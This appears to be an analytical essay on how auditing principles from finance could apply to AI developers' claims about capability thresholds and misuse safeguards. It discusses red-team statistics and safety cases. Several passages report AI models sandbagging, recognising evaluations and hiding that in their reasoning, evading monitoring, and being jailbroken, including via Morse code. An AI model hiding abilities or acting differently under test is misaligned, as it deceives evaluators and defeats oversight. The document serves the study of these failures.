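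A company at serious risk of failing can still receive a clean opinion, because the opinion is about its accounts. Suppose the bicycle maker will run out of cash in June unless its bank renews a loan, and it explains this clearly in its accounts. The auditor gives a clean opinion and adds a section headed "Material Uncertainty Related to Going Concern". If the company doesn't explain the risk adequately, the auditor must give a qualified or adverse opinion. If the company has no realistic alternative to closing down but prepares its accounts as a going concern, the opinion must be adverse.

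Even when auditors find no material uncertainty, their reports must have a section on going concern. In it, the auditor concludes that the going concern basis is appropriate and states that they have "not identified a material uncertainty". The second statement is the closest to a prediction, and the auditor words it negatively even in an audit that gives reasonable assurance. The auditor adds that these conclusions use evidence up to the date of the report and "are not a guarantee" that the company will survive. The IAASB explains that an auditor "cannot predict" the events that might put a company out of business.

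If there is a material uncertainty, or if management needed significant judgment to conclude that there wasn't one, the auditor of a listed company must also describe how they evaluated management's assessment. This gives investors some idea of how close the decision was.

### How to judge auditors' warnings

Readers can compare going concern reports with what happened later. But if a company fails without a warning from its auditor, or survives after one, that doesn't prove the auditor made a mistake. The failure may have had a cause nobody could have foreseen, and the surviving company's plans may have worked. A warning can also change the outcome, for example by frightening lenders away or persuading the owners to put in more money.

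Error rates for these warnings are easy to misread. Suppose auditors report on 10,000 companies and warn about 300 of them. Within a year, 100 of the 10,000 fail, including 50 that the auditors had warned about.

| | Failed | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor gave a warning | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Auditor gave no warning | 50 | 9,650 | 9,700 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The auditors' warnings would be useful to lenders, because companies with a warning were roughly 32 times as likely to fail as the others (about 17% compared with about 0.5%). This is true even though the auditors look bad on two other measures, since half of the failed companies had no warning and 83% of the companies with a warning survived.

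A report without a warning was much less useful, lowering the estimated chance of failure only from 1% to about 0.5%. Readers who took it to mean that a company would survive were nearly always right, but mainly because 99% of companies survived anyway.

The rates also depend on which companies a study includes. A larger share of companies with warnings would probably fail in a sample of companies already in financial trouble than in a sample of all listed companies, even if auditors were equally skilled in both groups. A published error rate therefore means little unless readers know the sample, the period and how many companies in the sample failed.

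Clean opinions on AI safety would have the same weakness as going concern reports without a warning, and it would take a long time to find out how skilled the auditors are. If ten developers had annual audits for ten years, and the chance of severe harm were 1% per developer per year, the 100 reports would cover about one case of severe harm, which is far too few to judge auditors by.

### Targets and transition plans

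Sustainability reports often look much further ahead than twelve months. The international standard for assurance on them is ISSA 5000, available in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025). It applies to reports for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, although auditors may use it earlier. It permits both limited and reasonable assurance, including on information about the future. The IAASB, which wrote ISSA 5000, also wrote the more cautious ISAE 3400 on forecasts.

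ISSA 5000 can allow reasonable assurance on targets because the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the company will meet them. If a company plans to halve its emissions by 2035, the auditor may look for evidence that it has adopted the target, intends to pursue it, is able to do so, and has a reasonable basis for its plan. Board minutes and operating records can provide some of this evidence.

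At either level of assurance, the auditor checks whether the company has applied its reporting criteria properly. For limited assurance, the auditor also evaluates whether the methods are appropriate and consistent, and whether any changes since the previous year make sense. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must do at least one of three things: test the company's method, assumptions and data; develop an independent estimate or range; or use evidence from later events. Auditors use almost the same approaches for loan losses.

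ISSA 5000 also contains several rules that would be useful in AI safety:

- The auditor considers whether the company has left bad news out of the audit. An AI developer might want an opinion on its model's high refusal rate but not on how often the model evades monitoring.
- Being vague about something that the company could state precisely can count as a misstatement. A developer that knows how often its filters fail should not just call them "robust".
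- Exaggerated adjectives can also be misstatements if they suggest a better result than the evidence supports.
- The auditor's report must describe any significant inherent limitations, including those of information about the future.

### A net zero target

*A case study*, published in March 2026 by the professional accountancy bodies ACCA and CA ANZ, describes an auditor's work on the emissions target of ABC plc, a fictional maker of hygiene, nutrition and home products. ABC has committed to eliminating, by 2030, all greenhouse gas emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys. It emitted 2.10 million tonnes in 2016, the baseline year for the target.

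For limited assurance, the auditor asks ABC's managers about the assumptions in the plan and considers whether those assumptions seem reasonable given the company's operations and past emissions. The auditor also checks that the report distinguishes what ABC has done from what it intends to do.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor does all of this and takes further steps, such as tracing some of the 2016 figures to source records, recalculating parts of the planned reductions, and inspecting contracts or internal approvals for actions that ABC describes as committed. The auditor also works out an independent range for the reductions and checks whether management's assumptions fall within it.

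ABC's managers present the target as achievable. The auditor finds that parts of the plan depend on investments the company hasn't approved and on uncertain technological developments. The auditor challenges management to explain these dependencies more clearly, but doesn't reject the target. ACCA's *Policy and insights report* states the principle that assurance applies to how a company prepares and discloses such information, "not to whether future outcomes will ultimately be achieved". ACCA also warns that auditors still have little practical experience with the standard.

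An AI developer could get a similar opinion on a plan to meet a named security standard by the end of 2027. The auditor could check that the developer had approved a budget, started hiring, and told readers which parts of the plan depended on suppliers. The opinion would help readers decide whether to take the plan seriously, but it wouldn't cover whether the developer's models were secure in the meantime.

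ACCA and CA ANZ assume that the auditor has already found ABC's criteria suitable, so their example skips what may be the hardest step for an AI auditor. But it shows how much the criteria matter. ABC's emissions from purchased energy are 1.25 million tonnes when calculated from average emissions for the local electricity grids, and 0.20 million when calculated from data from its own suppliers, which provide mostly renewable electricity. An auditor could give reasonable assurance on either figure, because published rules define how to calculate both.

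### Conditions for higher assurance

Auditors of loan loss estimates have detailed criteria, a track record, many similar cases, and outcomes that start to appear fairly soon. Auditors of going concern assessments and sustainability targets have only some of these advantages, and auditors of AI safety claims usually have fewer.

| | Loan losses | Going concern | Sustainability target | "The safeguards are sufficient" |
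|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Detailed accounting rules | Accounting rules, plus judgment about what casts "significant doubt" | Published rules for measuring emissions, but the company sets the target | Mostly the developer's own |
| Track record | Past estimates and actual losses | Past reports and company failures | Past emissions, but few completed plans | Short, and partly about older models |
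| Time until the outcome | Months to years | About a year | Years or decades | Open-ended unless the developer sets a date |
| Similar cases | Thousands of loans | Thousands of companies | Few close matches | Many attempted attacks, but few models |

An auditor can give reasonable assurance on a sustainability target without most of these conditions if the claim is modest enough. ABC's auditor gives an opinion on how ABC prepared and explained its target, so the auditor doesn't need a record of companies reaching net zero. An AI developer can therefore get reasonable assurance either by making a claim that meets the conditions or by making a narrower claim that doesn't need them but is less informative.

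Criteria are probably the easiest condition to improve. Under ISSA 5000, an auditor may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law, or from a recognised organisation that follows a transparent process, unless there are signs to the contrary. This presumption does not cover a framework that a developer writes for itself. A regulator or standards body could provide criteria that qualify by defining, for example, what counts as a successful jailbreak and how long testers must try to find one.

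A better track record will take longer to build, because each new model starts with little history. Claims that a model is below a capability threshold will also accumulate slowly, because each developer releases only a few major models a year. Auditors would have few cases to learn from even if every developer recorded its judgments carefully.

Developers can also set an end date for a claim. This doesn't work for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because people can keep using their copies after the claim expires.

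Having many similar cases helps only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans, each with an independent 2% chance of default. It should expect 200 defaults, with about a 95% chance of between 172 and 228. The bank can make a good estimate of the total without knowing which borrowers will default.

Attempts to misuse a model are also numerous, but one successful attacker can publish a method for the others to copy. If 10,000 attackers each had an independent 1% chance of getting past the model's filters, about 100 would succeed, usually between 80 and 120. If they could copy a published method, many more could succeed. Loans can also fail together, especially in a recession, but banks have records of earlier recessions, and most borrowers aren't looking for weaknesses in the bank's credit model.

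An auditor might therefore be able to give reasonable assurance on a developer's estimate of how often known kinds of attack will get past a fixed set of filters over the next three months. The developer would need clear counting rules and a record of similar estimates. An attack that nobody has invented yet has no past cases from which to estimate how often it will succeed.

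## Evidence that a model is below a capability threshold

A claim that a model is below a capability threshold looks easier to audit than a claim about future attackers, because it is about the present and the developer has test scores to support it. For example, OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that two of the models could find software vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but none reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

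A test score shows what one team got a model to do, but the threshold is about what anyone could get it to do, including people with more patience than the testers or with tools that don't exist yet. The claim that a model is below the threshold is therefore partly a prediction. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, similarly argues that a capability claim applies only to a test setup unless it describes the elicitation behind it.

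To get from a score to "below the threshold", a developer has to assume that:

- the tests stand for the real danger
- the testers' elicitation came close to the most the model can do
- the model did not underperform, either on purpose or because it recognised the test
- tools and techniques that appear later will add little.

### An example with a score of 38%

In a hypothetical example, a framework sets its threshold at solving 50% of a certain kind of task, and a model solves 76 of 200 test tasks, or 38%. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of that kind, the 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 45%. An auditor can check the count and the interval, which both support the claim that the model is below the threshold.

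The table shows what would happen if someone with better prompts or tools could raise the score.

| Gain from better elicitation | Score | 95% interval | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 31% to 45% | Yes |
| 5 points | 43% | 36% to 50% | Yes, but only just at the top of the interval |
| 12 points | 50% | 43% to 57% | On the threshold |
| 15 points | 53% | 46% to 60% | No |

The claim holds if better elicitation adds 5 points but not if it adds 15, so the auditor's opinion depends on an assumption about elicitation that the 200 results can't settle. More testing of the same kind wouldn't help much. Running 2,000 tasks would narrow the interval to about 36% to 40%, but better elicitation could still add as many points as before.

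The developer could support the assumption by showing how the score rose as its testers worked. If they reached 25% on the first day, 35% after one week, 37% after two and 38% after four, they had probably got most of the improvement their methods could produce. If the scores at the same points were 20%, 26%, 32% and 38%, they probably stopped too soon. The developer could also report how much outsiders raised the scores of its earlier models after release. If the gains for the last four models were 3, 4, 6 and 14 points, a repeat of the largest would push this model over the threshold.

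Repeated attempts can matter as much as clever prompts. If the model had an independent 38% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would solve about 62% of the tasks within two attempts (1 − 0.62²). If it always solved the same 76 tasks and always failed the other 124, more attempts would add nothing. Most models are probably somewhere in between. The framework should therefore state how many attempts count. The right number depends on whether attackers can tell when an attempt has worked. Someone breaking into a computer usually can, but someone following laboratory instructions may need weeks to find out.

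In 2026, Anthropic had a real measurement that was even closer to a threshold. One of the two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research is for progress to reach twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. In a private version of its August report, the company gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

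A figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, so almost any change of method could push it above two. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the question and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the previous pace, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. An auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic calculated its estimate correctly and still had no good grounds for an opinion that the true figure was below two.

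### Do the tests stand for the danger?

A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the danger being tested, or pass one without being dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test of whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by gene synthesis companies. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only 1 of 10 pathogens. However, Anthropic plans to retire the test because the automatic grading might reject valid approaches and accept designs that have no biological function.

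Human judges can disagree about the same model. Three chemistry experts used a scale from 0 to 4 to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. With so few judges, the result depends heavily on whom the developer invites.

Developers also need to decide in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic decided that its model Mythos 5.2 was below its threshold for helping to develop new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. In one exercise he quotes, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but none of the reports so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If the developer has not set a trigger beforehand, it can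 choose which of these conflicting results matters more.

The claim that a model is below a capability threshold is easier to support with tests that any model above the threshold would pass. In CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the causes of problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so it treats a lower score as evidence that Mythos 5.1 can't replace them. A high score would be much weaker evidence that it can, because research involves more than diagnosing faults.

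Such tests become less useful as models improve. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. The most important evidence on whether the model could replace researchers was instead the staff's experience of working with it.

An auditor can ask for a written explanation of how each test relates to the threshold, and check that the developer set the trigger before it saw the results. If the developer has dropped a test, the auditor should find out whether it did so before or after the model scored highly on it. Staff impressions are harder to examine, but the developer could collect them as dated ratings from named teams, including teams that don't benefit from an early release.

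### Was elicitation close to the maximum?

*Frontier Lag* explains that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, points out that some models fail a task without tools but often succeed with a better setup. CoBench gives a small example of how the setup can affect a score. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, on this benchmark, although Anthropic staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for the kind of work it tests. This is possibly because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations with the same budget. Anthropic doesn't think this changed the score much, but it might not have looked for an explanation without the staff's experience.

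A model that declines to answer a dangerous question also gets a low score, whether or not it knows the answer. For some of its biological tests, Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Even this version sometimes refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspects that its scientific weaknesses were somewhat greater than the released model's. The company says this modestly reduces its confidence. It also describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as "challenging and error-prone", even for expert researchers.

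*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tool access and small changes to a model's weights or internal activity as two further ways to avoid underestimating the model. But a list of techniques doesn't show that testers tried hard enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 50% for its treatment of elicitation. The framework named suitable techniques, including prompt engineering, further training and tools, but did not connect them to the effort real attackers might make.

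An auditor needs to compare the testers' resources with those of the group the threshold concerns. If that group is well funded and has six months, and the testers had two weeks, the developer has to explain why the difference doesn't matter. The auditor can check the testers' logs for the number of attempts, the computing budget per task and the tools the model had, and for tasks that the model failed for trivial reasons, such as a crashed program or a time limit.

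A second team could also try to beat the developer's score. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information about it and little time, which can weaken their results. They propose three levels of access, ranging from only sending requests and reading answers to examining the inside of the model and receiving comprehensive information about it. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and access to its visible reasoning. It said it was collecting evidence on the model's abilities, not verifying claims about any particular Anthropic threshold.

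### Did the model underperform?

A model might score badly because it is hiding an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or because it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Current models can often recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. At the best layer of each of the six models studied, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7, which means it would rate a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

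A model's ability to recognize that it is being evaluated seems to grow with its size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of model size multiplied the measured ability by about the same factor. The study covered freely available models, including the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

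Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one 2026 study in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same, and another which found that noticing a test and acting on it are separate abilities. Much of this research also concerns how well a model behaves, not how capable it is. A model that refuses a harmful request because it suspects a test misleads evaluators about its behaviour, but suspicion invalidates a capability score only if it makes the model solve fewer tasks. Even so, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, which accountants would call a disclaimer of opinion.

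Developers check for sandbagging partly by reading transcripts. Anthropic randomly sampled 500 transcripts from biological and chemical tests of the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and 300 from cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. A grader model rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This is decent evidence against open and frequent sandbagging, though a sample of 800 could miss rare cases. It is weaker evidence against concealed sandbagging. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best of its models at controlling what appears in their written reasoning. Using a separate tool that translates internal activity into text, it found cases in which an early version apparently thought it was in a test but never said so.

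*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested more direct methods. A red team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A blue team then tried to identify the underperforming models from their answers, their internal activity or their response to further training. Better prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but further training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently did. This training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a rise in score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

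That drawback matters less for a threshold claim. If one demonstration raises the 38% in the example to 52%, the model can reach the threshold, whatever the reason for its first score. An auditor could therefore ask the developer to repeat its main tests after this kind of training and report both scores. An unchanged score would be much better evidence than the model's own account of whether it tried. But the red team built its models to imitate sandbagging, and the method might work less well on a model that had learned to sandbag on its own.

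### Will later tools add much?

Testers can only use the prompts, software and other models available at the time of the test. A released model's weights may stay the same for a year while users write better prompts, connect it to new software and combine it with other models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests were not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and noted that people often discover unexpected abilities after release. It cites a system that was already public when people discovered that it consistently gave instructions for building bombs to users who asked in Morse code.

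Some of a model's weaknesses look more lasting than others. Anthropic could partly correct the scientific failings of Mythos 5.1, such as its poor judgment of how much detail a task required, with better prompts and tools. But the model still rarely came up with new ideas, even after persistent effort. If the claim that a model is below a threshold depends on a weakness, the auditor can check how hard the testers tried to get around it. A weakness that shrank every time they improved the setup gives little support to a claim that has to hold for months.

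This is the only one of the four assumptions that is entirely about the future. The best evidence for it is a record of how much outsiders raised the scores of earlier models, which few developers publish. The assumption is safer when a developer keeps the model's weights private, because it can then limit further training and withdraw access if someone finds a dangerous technique. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can train the model further, and the claim that the model is below the threshold would have to cover whatever they manage to do with it.

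### Three claims a developer could make

A developer in the position of the 38% example could ask an auditor to report on any of three claims.

| Claim | What would make it false | Assurance an auditor might give |
|---|---|---|
| "The model is below the threshold" | Someone could get it to score 50% | Limited at most for a score this close, if the evidence on elicitation is good. Reasonable assurance might be possible for a model far below |
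| "Our tests did not show that the model reached the threshold" | A test did show it, or the developer reported the tests wrongly | Reasonable |
| "We cannot rule out that the model reached the threshold, so we applied the safeguards" | The evidence did rule it out, or the safeguards were not in place | Reasonable |

The claim about what the tests showed is almost entirely a record, but careless testing makes it easier to support. A developer that spent an afternoon on its tests could truthfully make the claim, and readers might take it to mean that the model is below the threshold. The auditor's report would have to describe the testing in enough detail to prevent that misreading.

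Careless testing also makes it easier for a developer to conclude that it cannot rule out a capability. But that conclusion requires the developer to apply stronger safeguards, so an auditor has less reason to suspect that the developer wanted it. Showing that those safeguards work requires separate evidence.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied a set of stronger protections called ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without deciding whether the model had reached a capability threshold that required them. Its policy at the time also required the protections if the company had not yet determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" such a threshold. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Opus 4 did clearly better on the main tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". The company kept the option of removing the protections if it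 later concluded that the model was below the threshold. An auditor could have checked the test results, the wording of the policy, and whether the new filters were in place without settling how dangerous the model was.

OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5 later in 2025. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the model as though it could.

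In the September 2026 case of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model can significantly help people with basic training to make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had conservatively treated earlier models as able to do so, and it applied the same kind of protections to this more capable one. Such caution can soon prove justified. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and by 3 September it had concluded that the model had reached it.

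In most frameworks, a developer that assumes as a precaution that a model has reached one threshold must still make the harder claim that it is below a higher one. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, it also had to rule out the need for stronger protections. With Mythos 5.1, it treated the threshold for known weapons as met but claimed that the model was below the threshold for new ones. It still applied some extra restrictions on biological research, so that a mistake about the higher threshold would do less damage.

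Taking precautions can also make a developer less interested in finding out what its models can do. Anthropic writes that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant protections are already in place. That is a sensible use of staff time, but readers may no longer be able to tell whether models are slightly or far above the threshold. An auditor should check that the developer keeps measuring capabilities, especially if the same tests help to show how close its models are to the next threshold.

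### Safety margins and re-testing

A developer can apply the safeguards at a score lower than 50%. The gap between that score and 50% is a safety margin, and it should cover everything that could make the true figure higher than the measured one. In the example, the developer might allow 7 points for sampling error and 5 for better elicitation. If it expects new tools to add one point a month and re-tests every six months, it needs another 6. The total is 18 points, so the safeguards should start at 32%. The model that scored 38% is below the threshold but inside the margin, so the developer would have to apply the safeguards.

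Adding the allowances together is cautious, since they may not all be needed at once. It also means that some harmless models will get safeguards that inconvenience legitimate users. But a margin makes the auditor's work easier, because the developer has to put a number on each assumption. The auditor can then ask how the developer chose the 5, and check whether the gain from better elicitation on earlier models ever exceeded it.

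Such numbers have been hard to produce. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer, so that tests would give warning before models had grown enough to become dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. It could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal at the time but thought that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The policy that applied to Opus 4 uses the phrase "sufficiently far below", which also calls for a margin but doesn't specify its size, so two auditors could disagree about whether 38% was far enough below 50%.

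The size of the margin depends on how often the developer tests. In the example, re-testing every three months would cut the allowance for new tools from 6 points to 3, so the safeguards could start at 35%. But frequent tests can be worse if elicitation is rushed, and Anthropic extended its interval from three months to six in 2024 to avoid this. The longer interval would be worth it in the example if the extra time improved elicitation by more than 3 points.

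A fixed schedule isn't enough when a new model arrives between tests. An opinion on one model shouldn't carry over to its successor. For example, OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5.6 was below Critical was no evidence that Astra would be. Anthropic now publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It does the same within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

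Both of these triggers depend on a new model, so the effect of a new tool on an old model might not be assessed until the next Risk Report, which can be up to six months away. A developer could add triggers for that case, such as a published technique that raises scores on similar tasks by more than the elicitation allowance, or an outside team that beats the developer's own score. An auditor could make the opinion lapse when the same events occur, so that nobody relies on 38% after someone else has reached 50%.

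## Evidence that safeguards are sufficient

A developer that treats its model as dangerous has to show that its safeguards are sufficient. Most of the evidence comes from red teams, people the developer pays to get past the safeguards before real attackers try. Red teams produce counts of blocked requests and hours spent, but whether safeguards are sufficient depends on harm. The developer therefore has to explain what the test results imply about harm, and an auditor has to check each step of that argument.

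In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Google DeepMind says in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that it aims to justify releases with safety cases showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low".

### From test results to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a full argument for a hypothetical developer. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Without safeguards, the developer's assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer claims that, with safeguards, the expected extra harm stays below a stated threshold, and supports this in four steps:

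1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team tries to get useful answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester fulfils as the hours add up.
3. The developer adds the time attackers would lose when it bans their accounts. A separate red team measures how hard it is to get around the bans.
4. An "uplift model" converts the delay into expected harm.

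In the uplift model, safeguards cost attackers time, and some attackers give up. The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who works for time t. Safeguards change only p(t). Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) extra days to get r requests past the safeguards. The chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards then equals the chance after r/Q days without them. The uplift is the harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the harm if the developer had never released it.

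A simplified example shows which inputs matter. Attackers make 50 attempts a year. With an unprotected assistant, an attacker who works for 60 days has a 2% chance of success, and one who stops earlier has no chance. The red team finds that the safeguards add 60 days to the time an attacker needs. Without any assistant, there would be 0.01 successful attacks a year, and the developer accepts at most 0.1 more a year because of the assistant.

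| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes a year | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 60 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Safeguards as tested | 120 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Same safeguards, more patient attackers | 120 | 15% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Attackers copy a published method | 70 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The developer meets its limit if 5% of attackers would work for 120 days, but not if 15% would. Red teaming cannot show which figure is right, because its result would be the same in both cases. If someone publishes a way past the safeguards, the red team's figure of 60 days no longer applies to attackers.

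Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their uplift model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". For instance, they assume that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects risk only by saving attackers time. They rely on "expert assessment" as evidence that these assumptions are conservative, that the test requests are representative, and that the estimates of attackers and harm are cautious. They call the result a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also warn that a developer may raise false alarms if it makes every input very cautious.

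The more recent *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty with inputs. It estimates harm from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then adjusting for how the developer releases the model, for example to everyone or only to trusted customers. It uses an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the uncertainty is tenfold before anyone estimates the effect of AI. Most of the other inputs are the paper's own illustrative guesses. The evidence is weakest on how much the conditions of release reduce harm, which is close to what an auditor of safeguards would need to know. The paper proposes no figure for biological weapons, citing too little evidence.

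Some researchers report uplift as a ratio. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), it is the chance of a successful attack with AI divided by the chance without it. A ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%, so an auditor would also need to know the chance without AI.

A developer can test part of the argument directly by comparing how well people do with and without the model. But a study may find "no significant difference" only because it is small. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If the study finds no significant difference, the researchers should test whether the effect lies within limits they set in advance. An auditor shouldn't accept that result as evidence of safety without this further test.

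### What a clean test result shows

If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of getting past the safeguards, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

If a red team makes 3,000 attempts and none gets through, the developer can be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than 0.1%. At that rate, about 100 of 100,000 hostile attempts would succeed. The true rate might be far lower, but 3,000 attempts are too few to show it. To keep the expected number of successes in 100,000 attempts to 0.1, the developer would need to show that the rate is no higher than one in a million, which takes about 3 million failed attempts with no successes.

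A developer can run fewer tests if it relies more on other parts of the argument. If the chance of severe harm is 1 in 500, as in the earlier example, 100 successes would mean 0.2 expected cases of severe harm. But the argument then depends heavily on the 1-in-500 estimate, which probably comes from experts.

### Attackers who learn

The 3/n rule gives too low a bound when attempts resemble each other. Suppose ten testers made the 3,000 attempts, each trying 300 variations on one idea. If an idea works either in every variation or in none, the team has effectively run only ten tests, and the upper bound is about 26% rather than 0.1%. Even with a correlation of just 0.05 between attempts by the same tester, a common statistical correction reduces the 3,000 attempts to the equivalent of about 190 independent ones, which raises the bound to about 1.6%. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming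 Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlations can, in the worst case, produce "dangerously optimistic reliability claims".

Conditions also change after release, because attackers drop methods that fail and share methods that work. Suppose a developer's test correctly estimates that 0.1% of hostile attempts succeed, and the model then faces 100,000 attempts in a year. About 50 of the first 50,000 succeed. Someone then publishes a method that works half the time, and attackers use it in 2% of the remaining attempts, which adds about 500 successes. The test result was accurate only for attackers who didn't have the new method.

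Measuring the effort needed to discover a method may therefore make more sense than counting attempts. A universal jailbreak is a method that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests, so one discovery can serve many attackers. The research organisation FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding one for each model in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Where its testers found none, it reports a statistical lower bound on the cost. An auditor could compare that bound with the budgets of the attackers the developer has in mind.

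Clymer and colleagues allow for the possibility that safeguards fail. In their example, the developer keeps testing after release. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the threshold, the developer fixes the safeguards or restricts access within one month. They simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In this simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because a novice needs a long time to complete an attack, so a one-month response would be fast enough.

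The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. News of a working method could easily attract them, which would shorten the three months. The approach also fails for harms that take only a few days to cause, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

### The limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, and manufacturers were starting to use complex software in critical roles. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that software met such a requirement before it went into service.

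If software has run for t hours without failing, and the observer had no earlier information about it, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). It therefore has a 50% chance of running for another t hours. To have a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, an engineer would first have to test the software for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

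The formula is a useful first way to interpret red-team hours. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that outside testers in a bug bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. On that evidence alone, there would be a 50% chance of finding none in another 1,000 hours, and a 9% chance of finding none in another 10,000. A thousand people could put in 1,000 hours in a single evening by spending an hour each. These odds leave out Anthropic's results from other testers, but attackers also had more time and more reason to keep trying than the testers did.

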